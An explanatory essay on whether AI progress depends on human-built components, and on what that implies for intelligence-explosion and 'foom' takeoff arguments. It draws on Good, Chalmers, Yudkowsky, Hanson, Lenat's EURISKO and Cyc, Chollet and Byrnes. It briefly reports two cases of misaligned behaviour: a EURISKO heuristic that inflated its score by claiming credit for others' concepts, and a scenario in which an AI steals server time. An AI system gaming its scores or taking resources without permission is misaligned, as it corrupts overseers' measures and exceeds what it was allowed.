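# Whether advanced AI needs human-engineered components, and what that means for an intelligence explosion

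## The intelligence-explosion argument and what counts as a human-engineered component

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI. The idea is usually credited to the British statistician I. J. Good, who thought that a machine clever enough to design machines would start a series of ever better ones and leave people far behind. Some critics accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that any system would advance this rapidly. They point out that capable AI relies on many intricate parts that people design, build and maintain. Whether the critics are right depends on what those parts are and which of them would still need people once AI had become good at engineering.

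### Good's argument

Good had the core of the idea by 1959. In an IBM lecture of that year, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, argued that once a machine is "good enough" people can put it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. The version everyone cites came six years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument a definition to stand on. It runs in four steps:

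1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. That is the intelligence explosion, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

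Good's move from step 3 to step 4 relies on an unstated premise that the machine can do *all* the design work its successor needs. If the successor needs twenty things and the machine can supply nineteen, the chain stops until someone supplies the twentieth. Good's definition covers this in a way, because designing a chip or a power station is an intellectual activity, and an ultraintelligent machine is better than people at all of those. But a real AI system may not meet that definition. It may be far better than people at some kinds of design and useless at others. Even a complete design isn't enough, since a chip factory has to be built before it can make chips.

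In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in a form that makes its weak points easier to find. He distinguishes AI of at least human level, AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). In his argument, people build the first AI and soon extend the method that produced it to create AI+. AI+ then leads to AI++ through a series of machines, each of which designs the next. This last stage rests on the assumption Chalmers considers crucial, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

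The total gain depends heavily on whether the thesis holds. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But in one of Chalmers's examples of how the thesis might fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then levels off about 21% above where it started.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible, and remarks that the difference between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The example is slightly awkward, since Turing's designs became computers only because other people supplied the valves, wiring and money.

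Chalmers's argument applies to any capacity, not just intelligence, if having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with still more of it. He suggests programming ability as one candidate, which brings the argument much closer to present-day AI. This example also exposes the unstated premise, because an AI that is superb at programming will set off the loop only if programming is what the next improvement requires.

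### Recursive self-improvement, takeoff and foom

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each improvement to AI raises the ability to make the next one. An AI that gets better at finding faults in the software that trains AI models contributes to this loop, while one that only gets better at writing advertisements does not. The loop can run through a company that uses this year's model to help build next year's, as well as through a single program that rewrites itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a related distinction from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In weak self-improvement, a system gets better within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. In strong self-improvement, the means of improving also gets better. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

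Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence to *k*, the average number of neutrons that one neutron in a pile of uranium goes on to produce by causing fission. If *k* is below one, each gain produces a smaller gain and the process dies out. If *k* is slightly above one, growth compounds steadily, much like that of the world economy. If *k* is far above one, there is an explosion.

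Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People call a takeoff fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, but they disagree on the cutoff. Chalmers gives "within decades" as a conservative estimate for each of the two steps beyond human level, and thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the second. A takeoff is also local or broad, depending on how many projects take part in it. Foom, Yudkowsky's half-joking term, is a takeoff that is both fast and local, in which one system outgrows the rest of the world.

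Whether a takeoff is local or broad depends mostly on whether improvements spread. In Yudkowsky's biological example, early humans steadily pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Countries, by contrast, copy one another's technology, so a poor country can grow faster than a rich one. A local takeoff is more likely if AI designs are so different that projects cannot trade what their systems have learned, and if the leading project keeps its best method secret. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local outcome, while the economist Robin Hanson leaned towards the broad one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) later published their debate as a book.

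The argument that AI needs human-made parts is a stronger objection to foom than to an intelligence explosion in general. If AI progress needs contributions from hundreds of firms, no single project can leave the others behind, but all of them together might still speed up enormously.

### What a coding agent is made of

A human-engineered component is any part that an AI system needs and that people designed for it, rather than one the system learned or made itself.

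A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often many billions, called weights. The training data are the examples from which the network learns. The training code, which people write, runs the network on an example, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. People do not write the weights themselves, and cannot read off from them in any detail what the network has learned. A finished language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot, for example, open a file. The harness (also called a scaffold) is the software around the trained model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks.

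Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, is one example. A programmer asks it to, say, fix a fault in a website. The model produces a command to open a file, and the harness runs the command and returns the file's contents to the model. The model then produces a correction, and the harness applies it and runs the tests. This cycle repeats until the tests pass or the programmer steps in. The process involves five kinds of human-engineered components.

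*Hand-coded knowledge* means facts and rules that people write down instead of leaving the system to learn them. Claude Code contains little of it. Anthropic gives the model standing instructions, and a team usually adds a file describing how its project works. The agent can draft that file itself, in which case the file isn't strictly human-engineered. In 2010, Chalmers already doubted that writing an AI from scratch, "complete with a database of world knowledge", would be the approach that succeeded.

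*Specialised subsystems* are parts built for one narrow job. To find every place where a certain function occurs, Claude Code calls a text-search program. To check whether its code will run, it calls a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor. People wrote compilers for other people long before language models existed, so compilers are borrowed components, but they still contain decades of engineering that the model did not have to learn.

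The *harness* is the loop just described, plus the permission checks that stop the agent from running a dangerous command without asking and the code that condenses a session when it grows too long for the model to take in at once.

The *training pipeline* is everything used to make the weights except the computers. It includes the training code and the data. People wrote most of the text in the data for each other, not for AI, so the engineering consists of choosing and cleaning it. For coding models, the pipeline typically also includes practice environments, such as a copy of a software project with a known fault, and graders that score each attempt, often by running tests. A programmer who uses Claude Code never sees the pipeline, and the finished agent runs without it.

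The *physical base* is the chips, data centres and power supply, and the factories that make this equipment. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and those companies depend on chip manufacturers and toolmakers that no AI company controls.

### Three ways of depending on people

"AI needs people" can mean three different things, so even a long list like this one does not show that AI could never improve without people.

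The claim that advanced AI needs human-engineered components can mean that people had to build the first system. This is true of every component above, and it is consistent with Good's argument, which starts with people building the first machine. Good thought that people would have to understand the human brain or human thought better before they could design an ultraintelligent machine, and he expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would then make all the later ones.

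The claim that advanced AI needs human-engineered components can also mean that it needs human-made parts to run. Claude Code would be a much poorer programmer without a compiler, and it could not run without electricity. But software costs almost nothing to copy, and a successor can use the same compiler as its predecessor. Physical infrastructure is a harder case, since chips wear out and whoever controls the power supply can switch the system off. That gives people leverage over an AI and may limit its size, but it does not prevent the AI from designing a better one in the meantime. In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, the AI starts by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing time on existing servers, which does not require building chip factories.

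It can also mean that people must contribute to the *next improvement*. This is the dependence that directly breaks Good's loop, because it contradicts the unstated premise. Suppose that each new model needs a new, harder set of practice tasks, and that only people can write them. Then no model can be trained until people have written its tasks, however capable the previous model is.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a published research system, rewrites the code of its own harness, which goes a long way towards what Good had in mind. But Zhang and colleagues observe that it still relies on external benchmarks and human-engineered evaluation criteria, so people still decide what counts as an improvement. This dependence may not be permanent, since they also mention a newer design, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluators evolve along with the agents. Their review covers published work, so it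 is a weaker guide to what the large AI companies do internally.

A component can move from one of these categories to another. A harness that people built for ten-minute tasks is just a part the system runs on until a new model can work for days and the old harness holds it back. Someone then has to build a new harness, and if only people can, the loop has a human step in it. But a harness is ordinary software, which coding agents produce, so AI may later rebuild a part that people built first. Who made the current version of a component is therefore weak evidence about who will make the next. The harness seems the easiest of the five for AI to take over and the physical base the hardest, because new chips and power stations have to be built as well as designed.

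In a middle case, AI does everything except one small step that still needs people. That step is a bottleneck, because it does not speed up with the rest and so limits the pace of the whole. Yudkowsky's uranium pile happens to illustrate this, although he warns against arguing from the analogy. In the first man-made chain reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the slow decay of fission products, and without them *k* would have been below one. The pace of the reaction therefore depended on these late neutrons, and it doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether the last human contributions to AI research would have a similar effect is a question for models of takeoff speed.

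There are three competing positions. The first, which Hanson has defended at length, is that capable AI is an accumulation of many engineered parts, each needing its own work, so no single system could improve fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. The second is that a simple learning method with enough data and computing power learns most of what people would otherwise have to build in, so there are few engineered parts to slow improvement. The third, which draws mainly on the engineer Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services, is that improvement comes from a whole research system of models, tools and people, which can automate itself piece by piece and accelerate without any one program rewriting itself.

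## The view that capable AI is built from many engineered parts

Much of this view goes back to the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, who wrote programs that improved their own methods but then stalled. He concluded that they knew too little about the world to keep learning, and from 1984 he had people enter that knowledge by hand. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson used Lenat's conclusion to argue that no single AI project would outgrow the rest of the world. Lenat's project never delivered what he hoped, but that doesn't refute Hanson's argument, which depends on a weaker premise than the project did.

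### EURISKO

Lenat's first program of this kind was AM, the Automated Mathematician. It began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for making new concepts. One heuristic, described in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. In this way AM arrived at the natural numbers, then multiplication, then the primes. After about 200 discoveries it began to produce useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat thought this happened because he had written the heuristics for sets, and AM was now working on arithmetic. He added some new heuristics by hand, and the share rose slightly.

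Lenat wanted AM's successor, EURISKO, to find new heuristics itself. It stored them in the same format as any other concept, so it could apply heuristics to heuristics. Lenat (1983) admits in *EURISKO* that the results were terrible for years. An early AM concept was a couple of lines of code in LISP, a programming language that suits mathematics, and a small change to a short LISP definition often gives another sensible concept. The code for heuristics came in chunks that averaged 60 lines, and a blind change to code that long usually gives nonsense. Lenat then split the heuristics into many labelled fields of about three lines each, and the changes started to produce useful rules.

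EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship has about 50 parameters, so nobody could check every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts for the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into rules that guided the next changes. One such rule was that the best design is usually just short of the most extreme one allowed. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast ships that had no armour.

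Lenat's own account gives reasons for caution about treating this as an early case of recursive self-improvement. After about every twelve hours of machine time, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. The winning designs relied on loopholes in the rulebook, and a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981. EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. It came nearest to rewriting itself when it modified its control loop, which Lenat had stored in a form it could change, but the modifications always caused bugs. Johnson describes one heuristic that did nothing useful but kept raising its score by finding the highest-scoring new concepts and entering its own name as their creator.

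In the 1983 paper, Lenat mainly blamed representation. He argued that blind changes work only when the format makes useful ideas short. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute AM's limits to its failure to discover powerful new heuristics for each field it entered. EURISKO eventually stopped making discoveries too. Lenat finally settled on a broader diagnosis. As Hanson summarises it on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that clever architecture is overrated.

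### Cyc

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) argues that a program can't learn much by reading until it already knows a good deal, and that without reading it has no quick way to gain that knowledge. He gives the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where "they" means the police. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar does not settle this, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. Lenat thought other kinds of machine learning had the same problem, because learning takes place "at the fringe of what one already knows". His solution was to have people write about a million facts and rules by hand. He expected that from the mid-1990s the system would know enough to acquire the rest through reading and machine learning.

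The project, Cyc, concentrated on facts too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that the staff found such facts by looking through random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. For example, in a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the head must be the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. The staff would generalise this to animals, add that an animal has only one head and keeps it for life, translate everything into a logical language, and check the result against what Cyc already contained. Since almost every such rule has exceptions, Cyc treats the rules as true by default and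 ties them to particular contexts.

By 1995 the Cyc project had taken 100 person-years of work and had about a million hand-written rules. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years and had tens of millions of rules. Liu's *Cyc* puts the totals at 30 million rules and $200 million. Lenat could not speed the work up much by hiring, because his company, Cycorp, found that larger teams usually got less done in total.

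The reasoning software grew as well. Cyc originally included a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle work out anything that followed from the rules. It was extremely slow, so the team added specialised reasoners, each for a narrow task such as solving quadratic equations, balancing chemical equations or following chains of location (Austin is in Texas, which is in the United States). Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Eventually Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the general prover and timed out. The team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

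This anecdote fits the view that broad competence comes from many special tools very well, but it is evidence about only one general method, searching for proofs in a very expressive logic. Other general methods may not be so hopeless.

The takeoff in learning that Lenat had predicted for the mid-1990s never came. Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, which required the developers to add new medical knowledge and build a new interface. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside Cycorp lukewarm, and suggests that this was partly because the system was closed. Liu is harsher, concluding that after forty years there was no evidence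 of general intelligence. Cycorp's secrecy makes Cyc hard to judge, but people would probably have noticed a system that could teach itself from books.

### Many parts without hand-coding

Lenat claimed that capable AI needs an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, and that people have to write this knowledge down. In the obituary *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2023) agrees wholeheartedly that an AI must somehow have lots of knowledge built in. But he treats the second claim as an open question, asking how anyone should encode that knowledge.

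Language models are strong evidence against the second claim. They learned a vast amount of common sense from ordinary text, and they easily handle the example of the police and the demonstrators. So Lenat's circle was not real, or at least it had a way in that he had dismissed. But if anything, these models support the first claim, since they became useful only after learning a great deal in training.

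The same distinction applies to parts other than knowledge. An AI system might need a thousand specialised tools even if no person has to write any of them. This weaker claim is much harder to refute than Lenat's, but it has less bearing on an intelligence explosion, because AI might write the tools.

The number of parts isn't fixed either. Cyc needed to record that a moose is not a mouse, and similar facts about every pair of living things. Covering just the 10,000 most common kinds would have taken around a hundred million rules. Cyc's staff instead pointed the system to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups are separate unless one falls under the other. Lenat and Marcus say that shortcuts like this reduced the work from a trillion person-hours to a few million. So even in the project that relied most heavily on hand-entered content, general principles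 greatly reduced how much people had to enter.

### Hanson's inference to a broad takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, they debated again in front of an audience at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. Hanson's argument has four steps:

1. Simple general tools exist, but broad competence comes from complex combinations of more specialised ones.
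2. So an improvement to one tool adds little to the whole, and progress consists of many small gains.
3. Different projects make these gains, and they trade or copy one another's parts and knowledge.
4. So a project that leads in one area still depends on others elsewhere, and no single project outgrows the world.

Hanson supports the first step by comparing intelligence to other complicated things. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports his view that academics like to reduce a field to a simple essence, while organisms and industrial economies advance through many small improvements. He expects intelligence to advance the same way. He also thinks human language and culture arose from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change in its architecture. This matters because if a single new mechanism had taken humans so far beyond chimpanzees, a single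 new mechanism might do the same for an AI.

The second step follows only if the parts are fairly independent. Suppose an AI's ability is spread evenly over a thousand tools. Doubling the quality of one tool then raises the total by 0.1%. But some tools make other tools, so a better learning method, or an AI that is good at programming, might improve all thousand at once. This is why Hanson cares so much about Lenat's view of architecture. In the foom story, an AI finds a better general design for itself, which improves everything else. If design matters much less than accumulated content, the AI gains little by redesigning itself and still has to acquire the content. Yudkowsky had called EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and Hanson thought he should at least take seriously the lesson that Lenat, its inventor, drew from it.

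Hanson reports that Yudkowsky answered that being able to generate specific knowledge from general principles is much better than being told many specific facts. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree. I think Hanson was right, since Lenat planned for Cyc to learn by itself eventually. But this doesn't help Hanson much, because the two sides still differed over how much knowledge a system needs before it can generate the rest.

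The third step depends on whether one project's parts are useful to another. In 2008 Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, translated into their own formats, because no other source came close to it in size and integration. He also thought AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing. One commenter asked whether anyone really imagined an AI that skipped curated databases and went straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is roughly how language models were later trained.

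Trade has held up better for other parts than for model weights. Claude Code, for example, uses compilers and chips made by others. Companies can keep their weights secret, and a rival can't buy only the chemistry knowledge in someone else's model, although it can train its own model on much of the same text.

The fourth step also does not follow from the third, because many small gains need not come from many different people. A company that could run a hundred thousand copies of a good AI engineer might produce all the gains itself, and it would have no need to trade if its copies outproduced everyone else's engineers. For Hanson's conclusion to hold, rivals must have comparable AI soon enough, or the gains must leak out. That is plausible if the leading projects are a few months apart, but much less so if one is years ahead.

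Hanson still accepts that an AI economy could grow far faster than today's. In his favourite scenario, which involves software copies of human brains, the world economy doubles in about a month instead of the roughly fifteen years it takes now. One of his chapters in the debate book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is titled *Emulations Go Foom*. But he claims that many owners and firms would share in the growth.

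### Marcus on innate structure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that children learn as well as they do because they are born with some machinery for learning. He argues that AI also needs built-in structure, including ways to represent things and reason about them with explicit rules. Lenat and Marcus apply this to language models. They list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, such as explaining its reasoning, revising its beliefs and keeping track of what other people know, and they argue that language models struggle with most of them.

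In one striking example from the 2023 paper, ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. But mistakes by chatbots of 2023 are weak evidence about what the method can never do. Lenat had called machine learning a "free lunch" tactic in 1995, and the 2023 paper uses the same phrase for neural networks, although they had produced fairly substantial results by then.

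They propose a hybrid in which a language model would supply breadth and a system like Cyc would supply reasoning that people can check step by step. Each could test the other, since a claim from the language model is suspicious if no logical argument supports it, and a logical conclusion is suspicious if nothing like it appears anywhere in human writing. The proposal does not depend on Cyc. A coding agent that writes a program and then compiles it is also a hybrid in a loose sense, because the compiler applies exact rules to the model's output.

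Marcus's argument supports Hanson less than it might seem to. If AI needs innate structure, people may have to discover and build it, which would delay the first very capable system, but its successors could reuse that structure. The missing structure would also be part of the system's architecture, and Hanson thinks people overrate architecture. If one missing piece were holding AI back, the project that found it might suddenly jump ahead of the others.

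### Chollet and Yudkowsky on tools and culture

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, focused on parts outside an AI rather than inside it. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence always belongs to a larger system of body, environment, tools and culture, and that improving the brain alone could not make a "brain in a jar" arbitrarily intelligent. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

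Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that all intelligence is specialised. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only a small and orderly selection of all possible problems. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, someone who knows this from the start has an advantage, but Laplace's rule gets to about three quarters within a dozen or so flips and close to 73% after a couple of hundred. It would do just as well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, where prior knowledge of the 73% coin would be useless.

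The example shows that a general method can lose little by having no built-in content. But a coin has only one number to learn, so the example doesn't show how much the method would lose on harder problems. Yudkowsky grants that every learner needs some experience, but he objects that Chollet gives no argument for the further claim that learners need so much experience that it slows everything down.

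Chollet's more interesting argument was that what a person can achieve depends on culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago could not have achieved much, because the knowledge and tools did not exist, and the cleverest people alive today do not take over the world. He thought that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no single AI will be able to do by itself what took all of civilisation. Yudkowsky answered that people are all built to nearly the same design, so the small differences between them are weak evidence of what a different design could do. He thought the difference between humans and chimpanzees was a better guide. He also pointed to games in which one program had overtaken everything people had worked out together. He argued that people do not combine their abilities very efficiently, citing the chess match in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat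 thousands of opponents who coordinated online.

These examples refute the general claim that no single agent can get far ahead of civilisation. They don't settle the question for AI research, because a chess player needs no laboratory, supplier or power station. An AI could use the books and software civilisation has already produced, so the external parts Chollet describes would hold it back only where it needed new ones that it couldn't make quickly.

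Chollet argued that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks, and that this is why science progresses at a roughly linear pace despite ever more scientists and better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the recent pace of science but blamed bureaucracy. He disputed the wider claim about bottlenecks by citing the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around them. This is a good reply to Chollet, but it fits poorly with foom, because the world economy grows through trade among millions of firms, much as Hanson describes.

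They disagreed most plainly about what limits AI research. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed, without giving evidence for the figure, that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because the researchers would have to wait for their experiments. AI would still advance as far in a year as it otherwise would in half a century.

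## The view that a simple learning method is enough

An obvious answer to Lenat is that nobody has to enter by hand what a machine can learn. This answer has two versions, which people often confuse. In the compact-core version, which Yudkowsky defended against Hanson, a few insights yield a general method of thinking, and the project that finds them first may pull ahead suddenly and cheaply. In the scaling version, the method is also simple, but it works well only with enormous amounts of data and computing power. Both versions deny that people must build thousands of parts into an AI, but they have very different implications for who could start an intelligence explosion and how much warning there would be.

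### Yudkowsky's case for a few insights

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky observes that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He takes this as a sign that brains do not become drastically harder to improve as they get better, though he admits the comparison is heavily simplified. He adds that people invented farming, science and computers although they could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change the brain's basic algorithms. He expects an AI's growth to be much steeper because it could make the equivalent changes to itself.

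In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares this to reinvesting the income from a bond. If the owner spends the income, the total paid out grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth is proportional to the current amount, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives exponential growth, *y* = e^(*mt*). Yudkowsky thought human knowledge already grew roughly exentially while human brains stayed the same. Once the results of research also improved the researcher, he expected progress either to peter out or to accelerate explosively ("go foom"), because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

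One commenter objected that *m* can have any value, so the equation allows both slow and fast growth. The quantity doubles every 14 years if *m* is 0.05 per year, and every seven weeks if *m* is 5. Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky could call a slow takeoff unlikely when he thought nobody could predict its course mathematically. Yudkowsky answered that human timescales are a tiny part of the possible range, so an AI would probably be either far slower than people or far faster. A later comment weakens this argument by pointing out that people do all the early work of improving AI, so its progress begins on a human timescale.

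None of this shows that only a few insights are needed. For that, Yudkowsky relied more on a comparison with chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our DNA but have no science or industry. He wrote that the gap in abilities "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, as in a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. He said "lightly" because humans and chimpanzees diverged long enough ago for much complex machinery to have evolved since.

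Yudkowsky's view of the mind changed less between 2002 and his 2008 debate with Hanson than it seems. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he wrote in 2002, describes a mind as a large system of interdependent, specialised subsystems, arranged in five levels from code up to deliberation, which sounds a lot like Hanson's view. In a post from the 2008 debate, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he still held that the brain has specialised parts that pass information around, rather like production lines. He concluded that an AI could not do biology research at a human level without a whole mind behind it, just as no global economy could make only toasters.

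His disagreement with Hanson was therefore about whether all the parts could belong to one system and come from one project. Interdependence between the parts helps his case for a sudden jump. If the parts are nearly useless without each other, an almost complete mind achieves little, and adding the last part makes an enormous difference. Hanson's view that there will be many small gains is most plausible if each part is useful alone.

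Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team developed the mouse and an early hypertext system, and demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. This gave the team a large head start on some of the most important tools of the century. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically more productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to a weak feedback loop, in which little of what the team produced made it better at producing more. His answer is reasonable, because improving a text editor does far less for its author's intelligence than improving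 the author's brain would.

### Why a lead might stay local

Yudkowsky argued that a project put ahead by a few insights could keep its lead because others could not quickly acquire its results. If two AIs with the same source code see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. They could work out a translation by looking at the same things together, but this would take effort, and far more if the AIs had different designs. Improvements to their code would also be hard to share, because a change that suits one design may make no sense in another.

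Yudkowsky also noted that in 2008, someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games, but not ready-made chess understanding to plug in. It was easier to have the program learn everything again from the raw data. He expected cheaper computing to strengthen this tendency.

He was largely right that the internals of AI systems are hard to share, given how little trade there is in model weights. But he assumed that rival projects would have incompatible designs, and they have mostly converged on the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers described publicly in 2017. Language models also have text as a shared medium, which his two apple-watchers lacked. Developers can train one model on text that another has written, which passes on some of its abilities without translating its internal concepts.

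### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make brain-like AI safe, thinks the scenario of a "brain in a box in a basement" is still roughly right. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet and that language models lack. He thinks researchers make up for its absence with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. He expects a different kind of AI to replace language models and to need very little of either.

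Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns nearly everything. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he notes that the whole brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome. People went from living on the savannah to building rocket ships without anyone modifying this design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but no simulation based on those theories can do what a cortex does. Byrnes infers that a very powerful learning algorithm exists and that no one understands it yet.

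Byrnes therefore thinks that neither people nor AIs will need to build a separate system for each job. If a firm wants AI to do industrial design, he expects a copy of the one general AI design to learn the job, much as a person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot within a few hours. Many economists would say instead that people must develop and integrate a system for the job, while many people who expect language models to become generally intelligent would say that other AIs will eventually do that work.

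He guesses that a human-level system would need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) to take between zero and 30 more person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. The scenario forecast *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

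Byrnes argues that language models owe nearly all their power to imitating human text, so they reach something like human ability early and then run short of people to imitate. He expects a brain-like AI to resemble AlphaZero, the program that learned Go and chess by playing itself. Such an AI would have to learn without human examples, so by the time it could match people, it would already have a method that could take it past them. Byrnes therefore expects a sharp takeoff even if AI contributes nothing to its own improvement, and he thinks recursive self-improvement would only shorten the end of the process. He disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point because he thinks an AI that is already superb at AI research has passed the stage that matters.

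Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that people would first build worse versions of the new approach and run them on the biggest computers available. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, he argued, someone would use a large cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. Developers might also combine early versions with language models, which would smooth the transition further.

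Greenblatt also argued that a simple core could still take a long time to develop. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain much of a modern language model, yet developing one took years of research. Future systems that learn the way AlphaZero did might also need much more computing power to surpass people than to match them. From the training record of a Go program closely related to AlphaZero, he estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

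Byrnes's answer was that the weaper versions would not count as impressive, because language models would already be able to do everything those versions could. This preserves the prediction of 0–30 person-years, but it makes the short gap partly a result of where he starts counting. The better language models get, the later a new approach becomes impressive, and the less work remains after that point. His answer also means that the new approach may arrive in a world where language models already do a lot of intellectual work, unlike the unprepared world of the basement story.

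One commenter argued that because evolution proceeds by small steps, the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Another replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Both are right, so the brain's history does not settle how abruptly people would succeed in copying it. The cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm will need little compute when people first get it to work.

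### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The scaling version has a longer record to draw on. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same sequence again and again. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first, then progress stalls, and eventually a method with less built-in knowledge and more computation overtakes it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), gives four examples:

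- In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- In Go, researchers spent enormous effort on avoiding search. Twenty years after the chess result, programs that combined search with learning from self-play made that effort irrelevant.
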